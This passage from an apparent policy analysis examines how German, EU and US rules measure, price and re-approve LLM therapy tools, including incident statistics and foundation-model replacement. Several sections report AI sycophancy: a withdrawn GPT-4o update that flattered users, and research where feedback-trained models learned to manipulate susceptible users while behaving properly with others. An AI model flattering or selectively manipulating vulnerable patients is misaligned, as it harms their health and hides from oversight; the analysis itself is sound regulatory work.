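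Patients don't have to answer the surveys, and makers may remind them only once. The questions appear inside the app, so a patient who deleted it in week 4 won't see the health question in week 13. The ordinance requires makers to include the answers of people who dropped out. It also calls for results that account for people who never took part, but doesn't specify how to score someone who gave no answer.

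The distortion could be large. Suppose that of 1,000 users, 600 improve, 250 stay the same and 150 get worse. If 40 per cent of those who improve answer, along with 20 per cent of those who stay the same and 10 per cent of those who get worse, the maker receives 305 answers. Of these, 79 per cent report improving and 5 per cent report getting worse, while the true figures are 60 and 15 per cent. The maker must also report the response rate, so a careful reader would at least know that most users hadn't answered.

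Some trials behind DiGA listings included many people unusually comfortable with digital technology, according to *Hohe Preise trotz mangelhaft nachgewiesener Wirksamkeit* (2025), FAU's press release on a review by Nikolas Dietzel and colleagues. AbEM can show whether ordinary patients use an app as the trial participants did, but it has no comparison group and stops at day 90. According to GKV-Spitzenverband, 83 per cent of patients don't use their app again after the prescribed period, and AbEM doesn't show whether they stay well.

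The validated questionnaires should be more useful. BfArM will publish a list of suitable ones, and for depression the PHQ-9 is an obvious candidate. Its ninth item covers thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. Makers will report statistics on the scores and, depending on the questionnaire, further data. BfArM could use this provision to request the number of patients whose answer to the ninth item got worse. Reporting this number would take makers very little work, though the first figures wouldn't be available until 2029 and would still come only from volunteers.

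### How results enter the price

From 2026, the 2024 law also requires at least 20 per cent of a negotiated DiGA price to depend on results, including in agreements concluded earlier. At the average negotiated price of 227 euros, that is about 45 euros per prescription. For a mental health app with 4,900 activations a year, around 220,000 euros would depend on results. The ministry left the insurers' association and the makers to decide how AbEM results should affect this part of the price.

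The timetable makes the negotiators' task harder. The price rule has applied since January 2026, but the first AbEM data are not due until April 2027. For a year after that, use and dropout will be the only AbEM results available to them. A law published in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), the federal law gazette, left the results-based share in place and added volume discounts from January 2027, of at least 2 per cent above 3,000 prescriptions a year and at least 30 per cent above 100,000.

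Insurers and makers, who disagree about most of the scheme, both want to abolish AbEM and the compulsory results-based share of the price. In a joint letter in November 2025, GKV-Spitzenverband's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen (DiGA) nach § 33a SGB V* (2025), the insurers' association and eleven makers' associations supported the aim of learning more about everyday care, but argued that voluntary surveys outside a study would produce distorted data and impose a great administrative burden. They also wanted to remain free to negotiate prices without a fixed share for results. After the ordinance took effect, the diagnostics industry repeated the criticism in an entry in parliament's register of lobbyists, the Lobbyregister's *Ausgestaltung der DiGA-Verordnung* (2026).

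Their point about distortion is sound for the surveys but not for the usage data, which cover everyone. The complaint about cost is less convincing if the ministry's estimates are even roughly right. In its draft, the ministry estimated that AbEM would cost all makers together 57,000 euros a year, or little more than 1,000 euros per permanently listed app, plus 183,000 euros once for setup. It estimated BfArM's cost at 79,000 euros a year, enough for about one employee, which suggests that nobody will examine the reported figures very closely.

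By contrast, GAIA, the maker of deprexis, rejected the planned version of AbEM but asked for one based on patients' outcomes (Lobbyregister, *Änderung der Anwendungsbegleitenden Erfolgsmessung für DiGA*, 2025). An outcome-based version would suit a company that already has good trial results, and it would also remove some of the incentives that could make an LLM therapy tool worse.

### Could the scheme reward an agreeable chatbot?

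To get good AbEM results, a maker needs patients who keep using the app and would recommend it. The maker of a scripted course can shorten the lessons or simplify the login, and the maker of an LLM therapy tool could also make it agree with patients more often. A man who believes that all his colleagues despise him may prefer a tool that sympathises with him to one that asks what evidence he has, although CBT depends on that question.

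OpenAI made a mistake of this kind in April 2025, when it had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users and endorsed bad plans. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Users in a trial had liked the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

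Experiments also support this. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained models to win the approval of simulated users, including in therapy-like conversations, and the models learned to manipulate those users. When only 2 per cent of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Such a pattern would hardly show in AbEM averages, and the manipulated users might even report high satisfaction.

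Real users also like models that agree with them. Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with about 2,400 participants, an agreeable model left people surer that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it, yet they trusted and preferred that model. Most makers of therapy tools presumably want them to sound warm, but Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in 2025 that models trained to sound warmer made more factual errors and more often confirmed false beliefs, particularly when the user seemed sad.

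None of these researchers studied a DiGA, and a clause in a price agreement doesn't train a model. But even a responsible maker that never trains on patients' ratings would be selecting for what patients like, though more slowly, if it tested two sets of instructions for the model and kept the one with less dropout. The proposed price cut for users who stop within 28 days would give makers more reason to do this.

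Supporters of AbEM can reply that a patient who drops out after two sessions misses most of the treatment, which is why human therapists worry about attendance too. Usage data are also the only AbEM data that cover every user. Patients use scripted programmes too little far more often than too much, so it is fair to give makers credit for patients who finish.

For an LLM therapy tool, more use is a good sign only up to a point. The ordinance already requires makers to state and justify the recommended minutes and sessions per week and the minimum and maximum duration of treatment, and these figures can be used to set that point. Suppose a maker recommends 60 minutes a week and tests two versions of its tool. With the first, 30 per cent of patients drop out and the heaviest user spends 180 minutes a week. With the second, 20 per cent drop out, but a quarter of patients exceed 200 minutes a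 week and one reaches 1,500, which is more than three and a half hours a day. Negotiators who looked only at dropout would pay more for the second version. They could instead reward the share of patients who stay near the recommended amount and, once the questionnaires are available, the improvement in symptoms. Patients who drop out would count as not improved.

Data on repeat prescriptions also need careful interpretation. Makers must report how many patients continue directly with a second prescription. GKV-Spitzenverband says that 17 per cent of patients get at least one further prescription, and doubts that medical need is always the reason, because some makers repeatedly remind patients to ask for one. If the share rose for an LLM therapy tool, BfArM couldn't tell from that figure alone whether the cause was persistent depression, better marketing or dependence on the tool.

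### Reports of serious incidents

EU device law defines an incident broadly, including malfunctions, declines in performance, inadequate instructions and undesirable side effects. An incident is serious if it led, or might have led, to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. The maker must report a serious incident once a causal link with the device is reasonably possible, and within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and two days for a serious threat to public health. A maker that is unsure whether an event is reportable must still report it. The maker must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents if the rise could alter the balance of benefit and risk.

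In the United States, makers normally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury to which their device may have contributed. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to contribute to one if it happened again. Hospitals and some other facilities must also file reports, but doctors' private practices don't have to. Makers in the TEMPO pilot also send the FDA interim reports on adverse events.

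Under these rules, a tool's failure to catch a suicidal message could count as a serious incident in the EU even if the patient survives unharmed, because the definition includes the words "might have led". But somebody has to notice the failure before it can be reported. A failed insulin pump may leave an error log and a broken part, whereas a chatbot that gives bad advice has usually run normally, and its reply may look reasonable to anyone who doesn't know the patient.

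A harmful conversation reaches the maker as an incident only if the patient tells a doctor about the deterioration, the doctor asks about apps, and one of them looks at the conversation and complains. If each step happened half the time, the maker would hear of one harm in eight. The true share could easily be lower, since a doctor who certified the diagnosis in a single video call may never see the patient again. The patient may also have no complaint. If a tool agrees for eight weeks that her sister is selfish and she then breaks off contact, she may feel well advised, and the law doesn't treat a lost relationship as an incident unless her health suffers.

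The death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, in April 2025 shows how much can depend on the transcript. His parents searched his phone, found long conversations with ChatGPT about suicide, and sued OpenAI. Device law did not require a report because ChatGPT is not a medical device. But the maker of a listed tool could learn of such a case just as late, and might never learn of it if the family couldn't unlock the phone.

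### How many users does it take to notice a doubling?

Even complete incident reports would reveal a change only slowly. Suppose 1 in 1,000 users of a tool suffers a serious event, such as a suicide attempt, and the rate then doubles to 2 in 1,000. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of users needed in each period is approximately

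*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. With rates of 0.001 and 0.002, *n* is about 23,500. That many users would suffer about 24 events before the change and 47 after it.

Few apps have so many users. Patients activated the average DiGA about 12,000 times in 2025, but one obesity app accounted for 44 per cent of all activations. Without it, the average is about 6,800. The average for mental health apps is about 4,900. Some activations are repeat prescriptions, so the number of patients is smaller.

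| Share of events reported | Users needed in each period | Time for an average mental health DiGA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 23,500 | about 5 years |
| Half | 47,000 | nearly 10 years |
| One in eight | 188,000 | about 38 years |

BfArM would need these numbers both before and after the change. If it already knew the old rate exactly, about 10,000 users after the change would be enough, but an average mental health app takes two years to reach that many patients. In one year, the app would have about five events at the old rate and ten at the new one. Even if the rate hadn't changed, 15 events would split at least this unevenly between two years about 30 per cent of the time.

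The calculation is also valid only if people report equally often in both periods. If a newspaper story about chatbots and suicide made doctors twice as likely to report, the number of reports would double even if the tool were no more dangerous.

Insurers know who activated an app and who later went into hospital, so they could compare psychiatric admissions among a tool's users with those among similar patients who didn't use it. This comparison would include people who dropped out, whom the surveys mostly miss, and wouldn't depend on anyone attributing harm to the tool. GKV-Spitzenverband can't do this with the aggregated billing data behind its yearly report, but it cites studies by two large insurers, Barmer and Techniker Krankenkasse, that compared app use with patients' diagnoses. Several insurers would have to pool their records to get enough users, which the law would have to allow,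 and they would still have to find out what the tool had said to those users.

### Reading the conversations

Bad replies are far more common than serious events, so reviewers can detect a change in their rate much sooner. Suppose the share of sessions in which the tool says something clinically wrong doubles from 1 to 2 per cent. By the same formula, reviewers would need about 2,300 sessions from each period to detect the change. If they read one session per patient, so that no single patient dominates the result, an average mental health DiGA would supply enough sessions in six months. Reading 2,300 sessions at twelve minutes each would take about 460 hours.

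Reviewers who read session transcripts can catch where the tool missed a hint, agreed when it shouldn't have or made up a fact, even if no one was harmed. Over several sessions, they can also see whether a patient is withdrawing from other people. They can't see what the patient did afterwards, and a transcript of a telephone session loses the tone of voice. Repeating a test suite gives the tool the same questions each time, so the results are easier to compare, but only real conversations include the problems patients bring.

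Clinicians don't always agree on what a bad reply is. In October 2025 OpenAI published an evaluation in which psychiatrists and psychologists judged ChatGPT's replies in conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance. They agreed with each other 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so one clinician's judgement is not enough to pass or fail a tool. Having a second clinician read every session and a third settle disputes would more than double the cost of review.

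Language models can read every session for a fraction of that cost, and they sort simple texts well. *What Users Say About Reimbursable Digital Therapeutics in Germany* (Kinast and Ulrich, 2026) used GPT-4o to classify statements from 4,328 app store reviews of 44 DiGA. The researchers checked the results and found that the model had correctly labelled 99 per cent of statements as positive, neutral or negative, and 95 per cent by topic. Almost 90 per cent of the comments on effectiveness were positive, while 94 per cent of those on login and registration were negative. The researchers suggest using such analyses to complement formal monitoring. They would be useful for finding technical faults, but the ten topics didn't include side effects. A patient whose delusion a chatbot had confirmed would also be unlikely to describe the problem in a review.

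Judging a therapist's reply is much harder than deciding whether "the login never works" is a complaint, because "I've finally sorted everything out" may be good news from one patient and a warning from another. Even a fairly accurate rater can give a misleading overall figure. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of harmful sessions and 5 per cent of harmless ones. If 1 per cent of sessions are harmful, it flags 5.9 per cent of all sessions. If the harmful share doubles to 2 per cent, it flags 6.7 per cent, an increase of only about one seventh. If the harmful share instead stayed at 1 per cent but an update to the rater made it flag 6 per cent of harmless sessions, the overall figure would rise slightly more, to 6.8 per cent.

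Clinicians can estimate the rater's errors by reading a random sample of both flagged and unflagged sessions, and then correct for them. They would have to repeat this whenever the rater changed. The rater should also use a different foundation model from the tool, since a model that misses a hint as a therapist may well miss it as a judge. There is also a case for not training the tool on the rater's verdicts. When Williams and colleagues used language models as judges to filter the training data, the trained models became less manipulative in some settings but learned subtler forms of manipulation in others.

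Collecting this evidence takes away some of patients' privacy. Therapy conversations are health data, which EU law protects especially strictly, and patients would normally have to consent before an outside clinician read theirs. Removing names helps only a little, because a detailed account of a divorce in a small town can identify the person who gave it. Some patients would also say less if they knew a stranger might read it, and might leave out the suicidal thoughts that reviewers most need to find.

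Automated reading can reduce the intrusion. In 2025 researchers from OpenAI and MIT ran classifiers over more than three million ChatGPT conversations to look for signs of emotional attachment, without people reading the conversations. A maker could likewise have a model read every session on the maker's own system and send BfArM only the counts. Clinicians would still have to read some conversations in full, with the patients' consent, to check the model for errors. If people with paranoid thoughts refuse more often than others, the clinicians will see few of the conversations in which the tool is most likely to confirm a delusion.

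## Updates to the model and when they need new approval

Evidence about a therapy tool is useful only while patients are using the tool that was studied. The argument for reimbursement therefore depends on its fifth premise, that the product in use remains the one that was approved. No software maker can meet this condition literally, since all software needs bug fixes and security updates. The law instead lets makers carry out routine changes freely but requires them to report significant changes or submit them for reassessment. For an LLM therapy tool, the most important change is a new foundation model, and the model's supplier often decides when that happens.

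### Significant changes to a DiGA

Under section 18 of the DiGA ordinance, a change is significant if it alters information in the directory, with some exceptions, or if it significantly affects the app's safety, functioning or quality, its data protection or security, or the proof of its benefit. Changes affecting the proof of benefit include changes to the patient groups for whom the maker has proved a benefit or still intends to prove one, so the rule also covers provisionally listed apps.

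The Bundesministerium für Gesundheit rewrote parts of this section in January 2026, mainly to reduce paperwork. Small and purely editorial corrections to the directory entry no longer count as significant changes, nor do changes to certain information or new AbEM results. For small corrections, the maker sends BfArM a simple notice on an electronic form. It must bundle these notices and may send them four times a year for each app. The ministry's October 2025 draft had exempted fewer items.

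These concessions apply only to the directory entry. Replacing the foundation model is still a significant change if it significantly affects safety or the proof of benefit, even if the entry stays the same. The amendment also replaced a reference to the safety of "the medical device" with one to the safety of the digital health app. This should make it harder to argue that changes to parts of the app outside the certified device don't matter.

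The statute behind the ordinance requires the maker to report significant changes to BfArM without delay. BfArM then has three months to decide whether to adjust or delete the app's listing. If BfArM discovers a change that the maker should have reported, it sets a deadline for reporting it, normally of no more than four weeks, and can threaten a penalty of up to 100,000 euros.

The ordinance doesn't define how large an influence has to be to count as significant, so the maker is the first to judge. A maker that has tested a new model and found no difference in safety could conclude that it has nothing to notify, and BfArM would then never see those tests.

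### EU device law and the AI Act

The MDR requires the maker of a class IIa or IIb tool to tell its notified body about planned substantial changes to its quality management system or to the range of devices that system covers. It doesn't define "substantial", and much depends on the contract between the maker and the notified body. The MDR's rules on product identifiers are more specific. Software needs a new identifier if its performance, safety or intended use changes, for example through new or modified algorithms or new user interfaces. Bug fixes and security patches count as minor revisions, but a new language model would be hard to classify that way. These rules don't formally decide when the notified body must review a product again.

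Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after they go on sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications.

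The tool's maker would have to rely on the general words "foreseen or planned" to cover a replacement model, because such a model is not a system that continues to learn. If the maker writes in its 2028 technical file that it will move to the supplier's next model when the current one is retired, it has planned a replacement, but nobody has assessed the new model. A strict notified body could reasonably decide that the maker planned the switch but not the changes it would bring to the tool.

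Tools already on the market when the postponed high-risk duties begin to apply are generally exempt from them until their design changes significantly. A maker could therefore lose the exemption by replacing a retired model, even if the new one is safer.

### FDA rules and the plan for future changes

A maker with an ordinary FDA clearance needs a new one for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to the intended use. Under FDA guidance on software, the maker checks, among other things, whether the change creates a new risk of significant harm, requires a new risk control or significantly affects clinical performance. If no new clearance is needed, the maker records its reasoning and releases the update. It has to compare each update with the version the FDA last cleared, so small changes can add up to a significant one.

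These rules don't apply to Unpacked in the usual way, because the FDA has never authorised a version of it. Limbic's plan for the TEMPO pilot may require the company to report a new foundation model before using it, but the FDA hasn't published that plan.

An American maker can also have future changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The idea goes back to an FDA discussion paper of 2019. Covington notes that the first plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress had authorised them and before the agency had issued guidance. The guidance, FDA (2024), covers software functions that use AI and aims to let makers improve their models step by step. A plan has three parts, which a maker of an LLM therapy tool might fill in as follows:

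- *Description of modifications.* The maker will replace the foundation model with a later one from the same supplier. The diagnosis, the patient group and the safety software stay the same.
- *Modification protocol.* The maker will run 3,000 simulated crises and have clinicians rate 400 sessions without knowing which model conducted them. The protocol fixes the pass marks, starts the release with 5 per cent of patients and keeps the old model ready in case something goes wrong.
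- *Impact assessment.* The maker weighs the benefits and risks of the change, alone and in combination with other planned changes. A new model might recognise hints of suicide better, for example, but agree with patients more readily.

If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can carry out the listed changes without a new submission. *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a commentary by the law firm Fenwick, says the maker documents these changes internally, while changes outside the plan need a focused review or a new submission. The FDA's guidance contains a flowchart and six worked scenarios for deciding whether a change falls within the plan, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

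The same commentary describes a useful limit. A competitor that seeks clearance by showing its product is equivalent to one with a plan must compare it with the version from before any planned changes. Otherwise, a chatbot that had gone through three models without FDA review could become the standard for the next company's chatbot. Once the FDA clears a later version in its own right, competitors can compare their products with that version.

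### Can a maker plan for a model that doesn't exist yet?

A plan for updating a classifier that reads X-rays can be quite precise, because the maker will retrain the same program on more images and test whether it finds more tumours without more false alarms. The maker of an LLM therapy tool usually doesn't know the next model's design, training data or release date, so its plan can only describe what that model must do.

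That may be enough for many properties. A maker can decide today how many simulated crises the tool must detect, how quickly it must respond and how often it may give advice outside its intended purpose, whatever model it uses. The FDA's discussion paper supports this approach to some extent. Innolitics reports that pre-approval results would serve as a baseline, and that the maker would retest a modified device on the same capabilities.

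But fixed tests written for the old model are designed to catch that model's faults, so they become less useful the more the new model differs from it. OpenAI's GPT-4o update did well in evaluations and user trials, but the company soon withdrew it because it flattered people. A therapy tool's new model could likewise pass every crisis test and still have a habit nobody thought to measure, such as ending each session by inviting the patient to continue.

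A change plan could allow for new kinds of fault by including an open-ended check. Clinicians would read several hundred sessions with the new model and note anything that troubled them, whether or not it was on the plan's list of faults. If they found a new kind of fault, the maker could no longer rely on the plan and would have to apply to the FDA. Such a plan seems defensible when the new model comes from the same supplier and the tool keeps the same purpose. It would be much harder to defend if the maker changed suppliers, and it should not cover a new diagnosis, since the FDA expects planned changes to keep a device within its intended use.

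German law has no equivalent. Even if a notified body had accepted a planned replacement under the AI Act, the maker would still have to apply section 18 and notify BfArM if the change was significant. The European Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the MDR would introduce change plans agreed with the notified body, but BfArM would remain a separate authority with its own deadline.

### The FDA's questions about suppliers

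The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper deals with changes that start outside the maker's company. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three sources of change: the maker's own updates and retraining, the continuing evolution of a model, and updates by the supplier of the foundation model. The agency is considering responses that range from a note in the maker's quality management system to FDA authorisation before the change, with a predetermined change control plan among the options in between.

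Question 22 of the paper asks which changes makers could handle within their own quality systems, and question 24 asks how they should detect and evaluate changes to another company's foundation model. According to Covington, the agency especially wants to hear about contracts and technical controls. A contract might require the supplier to give a year's notice before retiring a model. A common technical control is version pinning, where the maker's software requests a specific dated version of the model instead of the newest one. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate both notice periods and version pinning now. Pinning helps only with changes that the supplier releases as a new version, not with unannounced changes to an existing one.

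The supplier influences more than the quality of the text. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), another law firm's article, mentions refusals, content policies, output formatting and version control, all of which can affect therapy. If a new model refuses to discuss self-harm in any detail, a patient who mentions an old scar may get a helpline number instead of a conversation. If it formats a warning differently, the maker's software may fail to recognise it and pass it on.

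The FDA also suggests a voluntary *master file*, in which a supplier would give the agency confidential information that makers could refer to in their applications. The file could include the origin of the training data, known failures in health care and commitments to announce updates. The maker would still have to prove that the finished device works. The agency concedes that suppliers have limited incentive to disclose this information. Innolitics thinks suppliers might disclose it to attract medical customers, which is plausible for a small supplier but less so for one with hundreds of millions of other users.

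The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce represents device makers and foundation model suppliers, among many others. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it says it wants requirements to rise gradually with risk and warns that abrupt category lines lead manufacturers to design around the lines rather than the risk.

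The Chamber makes this point about the FDA's risk grid, but it applies equally to updates. If every new model needed authorisation and no new instruction did, makers would rely on instructions as much as possible. Yet an instruction to "always confirm the patient's feelings before questioning a thought" could change every session, while a new model behind strict safety software might change little.

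Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that health care provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that these companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. This is a convincing reason not to hold doctors responsible, since a psychiatrist who prescribed a tool in March can't test it again after an update in June. But "developer" can mean either the company that makes the tool or the one that supplies its AI model, and the maker, which has to evaluate the finished device, may know little about the new model.

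Other companies mostly want clarity. MedTech Dive quotes Elad Walach, head of the imaging software company Aidoc, who called guidance on generative AI helpful but not critical. Sharif Vakili of UpDoc praised the paper and feared inconsistent rules if the FDA did not lead. Reuter reports that patients also sent comments. Patient groups had earlier asked for broader oversight of generative AI in mental health, which would presumably include telling patients when a tool's model changes.

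The paper leaves open whether the FDA would need new powers from Congress, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. In the meantime, a maker may be able to negotiate a change plan for a therapy tool, since the FDA authorised the first such plans before it had guidance on them.

### Five changes under four sets of rules

The table shows how the rules would probably treat five changes to an LLM therapy tool for depression. It assumes that the AI Act's high-risk duties already apply, and that the tool has a DiGA listing, a CE mark and an FDA clearance without a change plan.

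| Change | DiGA section 18 | MDR | AI Act | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction to the model | No notice if the effect on safety and benefit is slight | The maker tests and documents it | Not substantial if the tool still complies | The maker documents it if the effect is slight |
| Stricter crisis detector | Notice, because it affects safety | Probably review by the notified body | Substantial only if unplanned and it affects compliance | Probably a new submission |
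| Replacement of a retired foundation model | Notice | Review by the notified body | Probably substantial unless planned | New submission |
| New voice interface | Notice | Review by the notified body | Probably substantial unless planned | Probably a new submission |
| New diagnosis | Notice, with evidence for the new patients | New clinical evaluation and review | Substantial unless the first assessment covered it | New submission |

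The four sets of rules agree most clearly about updates that extend a tool to a new diagnosis, and all four would normally require another review. A tool that helps people with depression may harm people with an eating disorder, for whom ordinary advice about regular exercise can be dangerous. The original trial provides no evidence about this second group.

The rules for reporting changes are least reliable when a maker rewords the model's instructions, because the maker alone decides whether the effect is slight. Makers of LLM tools may reword instructions every week. A maker could reduce the risk by running its full set of safety tests after every rewording and reporting any change that moved a result beyond a fixed limit. The decision to report would then be based on test results rather than the maker's impression of how small the edit was.

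Review can also do harm by delaying improvements such as the stricter detector. An average mental health DiGA gets about 1,200 activations a quarter. If 2 per cent of those users disclose suicidal thoughts, that is about 24 people. A detector that misses one in ten would overlook two or three of them, compared with about one for a detector that misses one in twenty. Delaying the stricter detector by three months would therefore mean roughly one more missed patient. But a stricter detector also produces more false alarms, so a quick check before release is still sensible. Agreeing on such improvements in advance would make the check quicker.

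Adding a voice interface to a typed tool affects more than convenience because it introduces speech recognition, which can mishear a mumbled sentence or an unfamiliar accent. The voice interface may also make patients more attached to the tool, and a trial of the typed version can't measure either effect.

### How long foundation models last

Suppliers regularly withdraw older models, mainly because running many versions at once is expensive. Once a supplier has switched off a model, a tool that depends on it stops working unless the maker has moved to another. Some recent examples show how long developers could use a model:

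| Model | Released | Withdrawn | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | March 2024 | January 2026 | 22 months |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, second version (Google) | September 2024 | September 2025 | 12 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version (Anthropic) | October 2024 | October 2025 | 12 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 months |
| GPT-4.5 preview (OpenAI) | February 2025 | July 2025 | Under 5 months |

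GPT-4.5 was only a preview, which no maker should put into a medical device. OpenAI has kept some other versions much longer. In September 2025 it scheduled the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, for shutdown in March 2026. Anthropic has a published policy of giving at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. Amazon has promised at least 12 months of availability and six months' notice for models on Bedrock, its cloud service that resells models from several companies.

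A provisional DiGA listing lasts 12 to 24 months, and the average so far is 20. Suppose a model is available for 12 months and the maker needs the first three to test it and build it into the product. Each model can then be used with patients for nine months. Even if those nine months start on the day of the listing, the maker will have to replace the model in month 9 and again in month 18. A model that lasted as long as Claude 3 Opus would need replacing once, in month 19.

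Model changes become a problem before a tool is listed for reimbursement, because a notified body often takes a year or more to certify a device. A maker could easily receive a CE mark for a tool whose foundation model is about to be discontinued.

Sixty days' notice is also shorter than the three months BfArM has to decide. A maker that waited for the announcement would have to switch patients to the new model at least a month before learning whether the tool could stay in the directory, even if it needed no testing and notified BfArM the same day. Makers should therefore start work when the successor comes out. Anthropic released the successor to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in May 2025, almost nine months before it withdrew the older model, which is enough time to test the new model, notify BfArM and receive a decision.

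Switching models can upset patients. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in its chatbot in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a familiar companion, and the company restored the older model for paying users within days. A therapy patient in week 5 may be just as attached. Makers could reduce the upset by letting patients finish their 90 days on the old model, if the supplier gives enough notice.

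### A trial interrupted by a new model

In the earlier example of a provisional listing, the study enrols 300 people, 25 a month, and half of them use the tool for twelve weeks. If the supplier retires the model at the end of month 9, about 75 of the 150 people who use the tool finish with the old model, 37 or 38 change models partway through treatment, and another 37 or 38 use only the successor.

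The study will still produce an average for all 150, and that average could satisfy the requirement for a positive care effect. But it combines results from the old model and its successor, and new patients will get only the successor, for which the study provides little evidence.

Suppose the old model had an effect size of 0.4 and its successor had no effect. If the study compared the people who used only one model with the control patients who joined at the same time, it would have only about a 30 per cent chance of detecting the difference between the models. If it missed the difference, BfArM might grant a permanent listing based on a benefit that the tool no longer had.

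This is an extreme case, since two capable language models with the same instructions will probably have much of the same therapeutic effect. But a smaller loss would be even harder to detect.

### Bridging evidence

Discarding a trial's results every time a supplier updates its model would be wasteful. Drug regulators already accept bridging studies, in which a company runs a small additional study to show that existing trial results apply in a new setting, such as another country. Bridging evidence for a therapy tool would similarly show that results from a trial of the old version apply to the new one.

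Makers of generic drugs generally don't need to repeat the original trials if they show that their tablet puts the same amount of the drug into the blood at the same rate. No equivalent measure can show that an updated therapy chatbot works as well as the previous version. Competence scores can't serve this purpose because they hardly predict recovery even for human therapists. Limbic's comparison of four models therefore doesn't show that one can replace another without loss of benefit.

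Safety is easier to compare between an old model and its successor because the maker can give both the same test conversations. The maker should compare the results case by case as well as on average. Suppose the old model detects 900 of 1,000 simulated crises and the successor detects 920. The successor catches 70 of the 100 cases that the old model missed, but it misses 50 that the old model caught. The detection rate is slightly higher, but those 50 cases could have something in common, such as irony or a regional expression. Clinicians should read all 50 before anyone decides that the new version is safer.

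The next step is to compare whole sessions. Clinicians could rate conversations with the old and new versions without knowing which was which. The maker could also check whether the new version sets homework as often, challenges unhelpful thoughts as readily and keeps patients talking for a similar time. Large differences would suggest that the trial result may not apply to the new version. It is reassuring if the differences are small, but this comparison can't show what happens to patients over two months.

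To find that out, the maker has to measure symptoms. It could randomly assign consenting patients to the old or the new version while both are available, and compare their depression scores after twelve weeks. Suppose the original effect was 0.4 and BfArM wanted to know that the new version kept at least half of it. Ruling out a loss of more than 0.2 with the usual certainty would take about 390 people on each version, if the two are equally good. The total of 780 is larger than the 300 in the original study because showing that two treatments are nearly equal usually takes more people than showing that one works.

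Still, this comparison is more practical than it sounds, because everyone in it gets a treatment and the maker already has the patients. At 200 new patients a month, recruitment would take about four months and treatment another three. Those seven months would just fit between the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's successor and the older model's retirement nine months later. If only half the patients agreed to take part and completed the final questionnaire, recruitment would take eight months and the comparison would not fit. A small maker would have to accept a less certain result or run the comparison jointly with other makers that use the same model, though their tools would differ in other ways.

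BfArM could make comparisons between old and new models more likely by publishing what evidence it would accept. Makers don't currently know whether test conversations are enough or whether BfArM will require symptom scores, and may find out only after the old model is no longer available.

### Three ways to build the tool

One solution is to freeze the model. Some companies publish their models for download, including Llama 3, one of the models in Limbic's comparison. A maker can run a copy on its own servers, where no supplier can retire it, so the model used in the trial can stay in use for years. A maker that wants a clean trial result would do well to run its own copy throughout the study, or to get a supplier's written promise to keep one version available until the study ends.

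Freezing a model also preserves its faults. If researchers discover that it confirms delusions when patients write in short sentences, the maker can add a filter, but switching to a better model would give up the advantage of freezing. A tool frozen in 2026 would also seem dated by 2029, and patients who found it less capable than a free general assistant might use the assistant instead. The maker also has to pay for and secure its own servers.

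A second design, which Limbic uses, puts a checking layer around a replaceable model. The maker can keep the layer the same when the model changes, so the bridging evidence has less to cover. The maker can also move to another model supplier if a contract ends badly.

The layer may not work equally well with every model, however. Suppose the old model drafts a harmful reply once in 1,000 messages and the layer stops 90 per cent of them, so patients receive one in every 10,000 messages. The new model drafts half as many harmful replies, but they are subtler and the layer stops only 50 per cent. Patients then receive a harmful reply once in 4,000 messages, two and a half times as often as before. A maker would miss this if it tested the model and the layer separately, which is a good reason for the FDA's insistence on evaluating the finished device.

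Running a new trial for each version would provide the strongest evidence, but it would take too long to be useful as a general rule. The study in the example takes 17 months, and a model with a 12-month life would be gone months before it ended. Either patients would always be using a version whose trial had not finished, or the maker would have to keep an old model to have a valid result. Few small companies could afford a trial every year.

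The checking layer is probably the best design for a tool that has to last, provided the maker froze the model during the original trial and tests every successor inside the finished product. Before switching to a very different model, the maker should randomly assign users to the old or new one and compare their symptom scores. New trials are worth their cost when the maker adds a diagnosis, switches from typed to spoken conversation, or finds in bridging tests that the successor conducts therapy differently. A maker that can't afford any of this can still freeze its model and disclose the model's age publicly.

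## Changes in behaviour that no one declared

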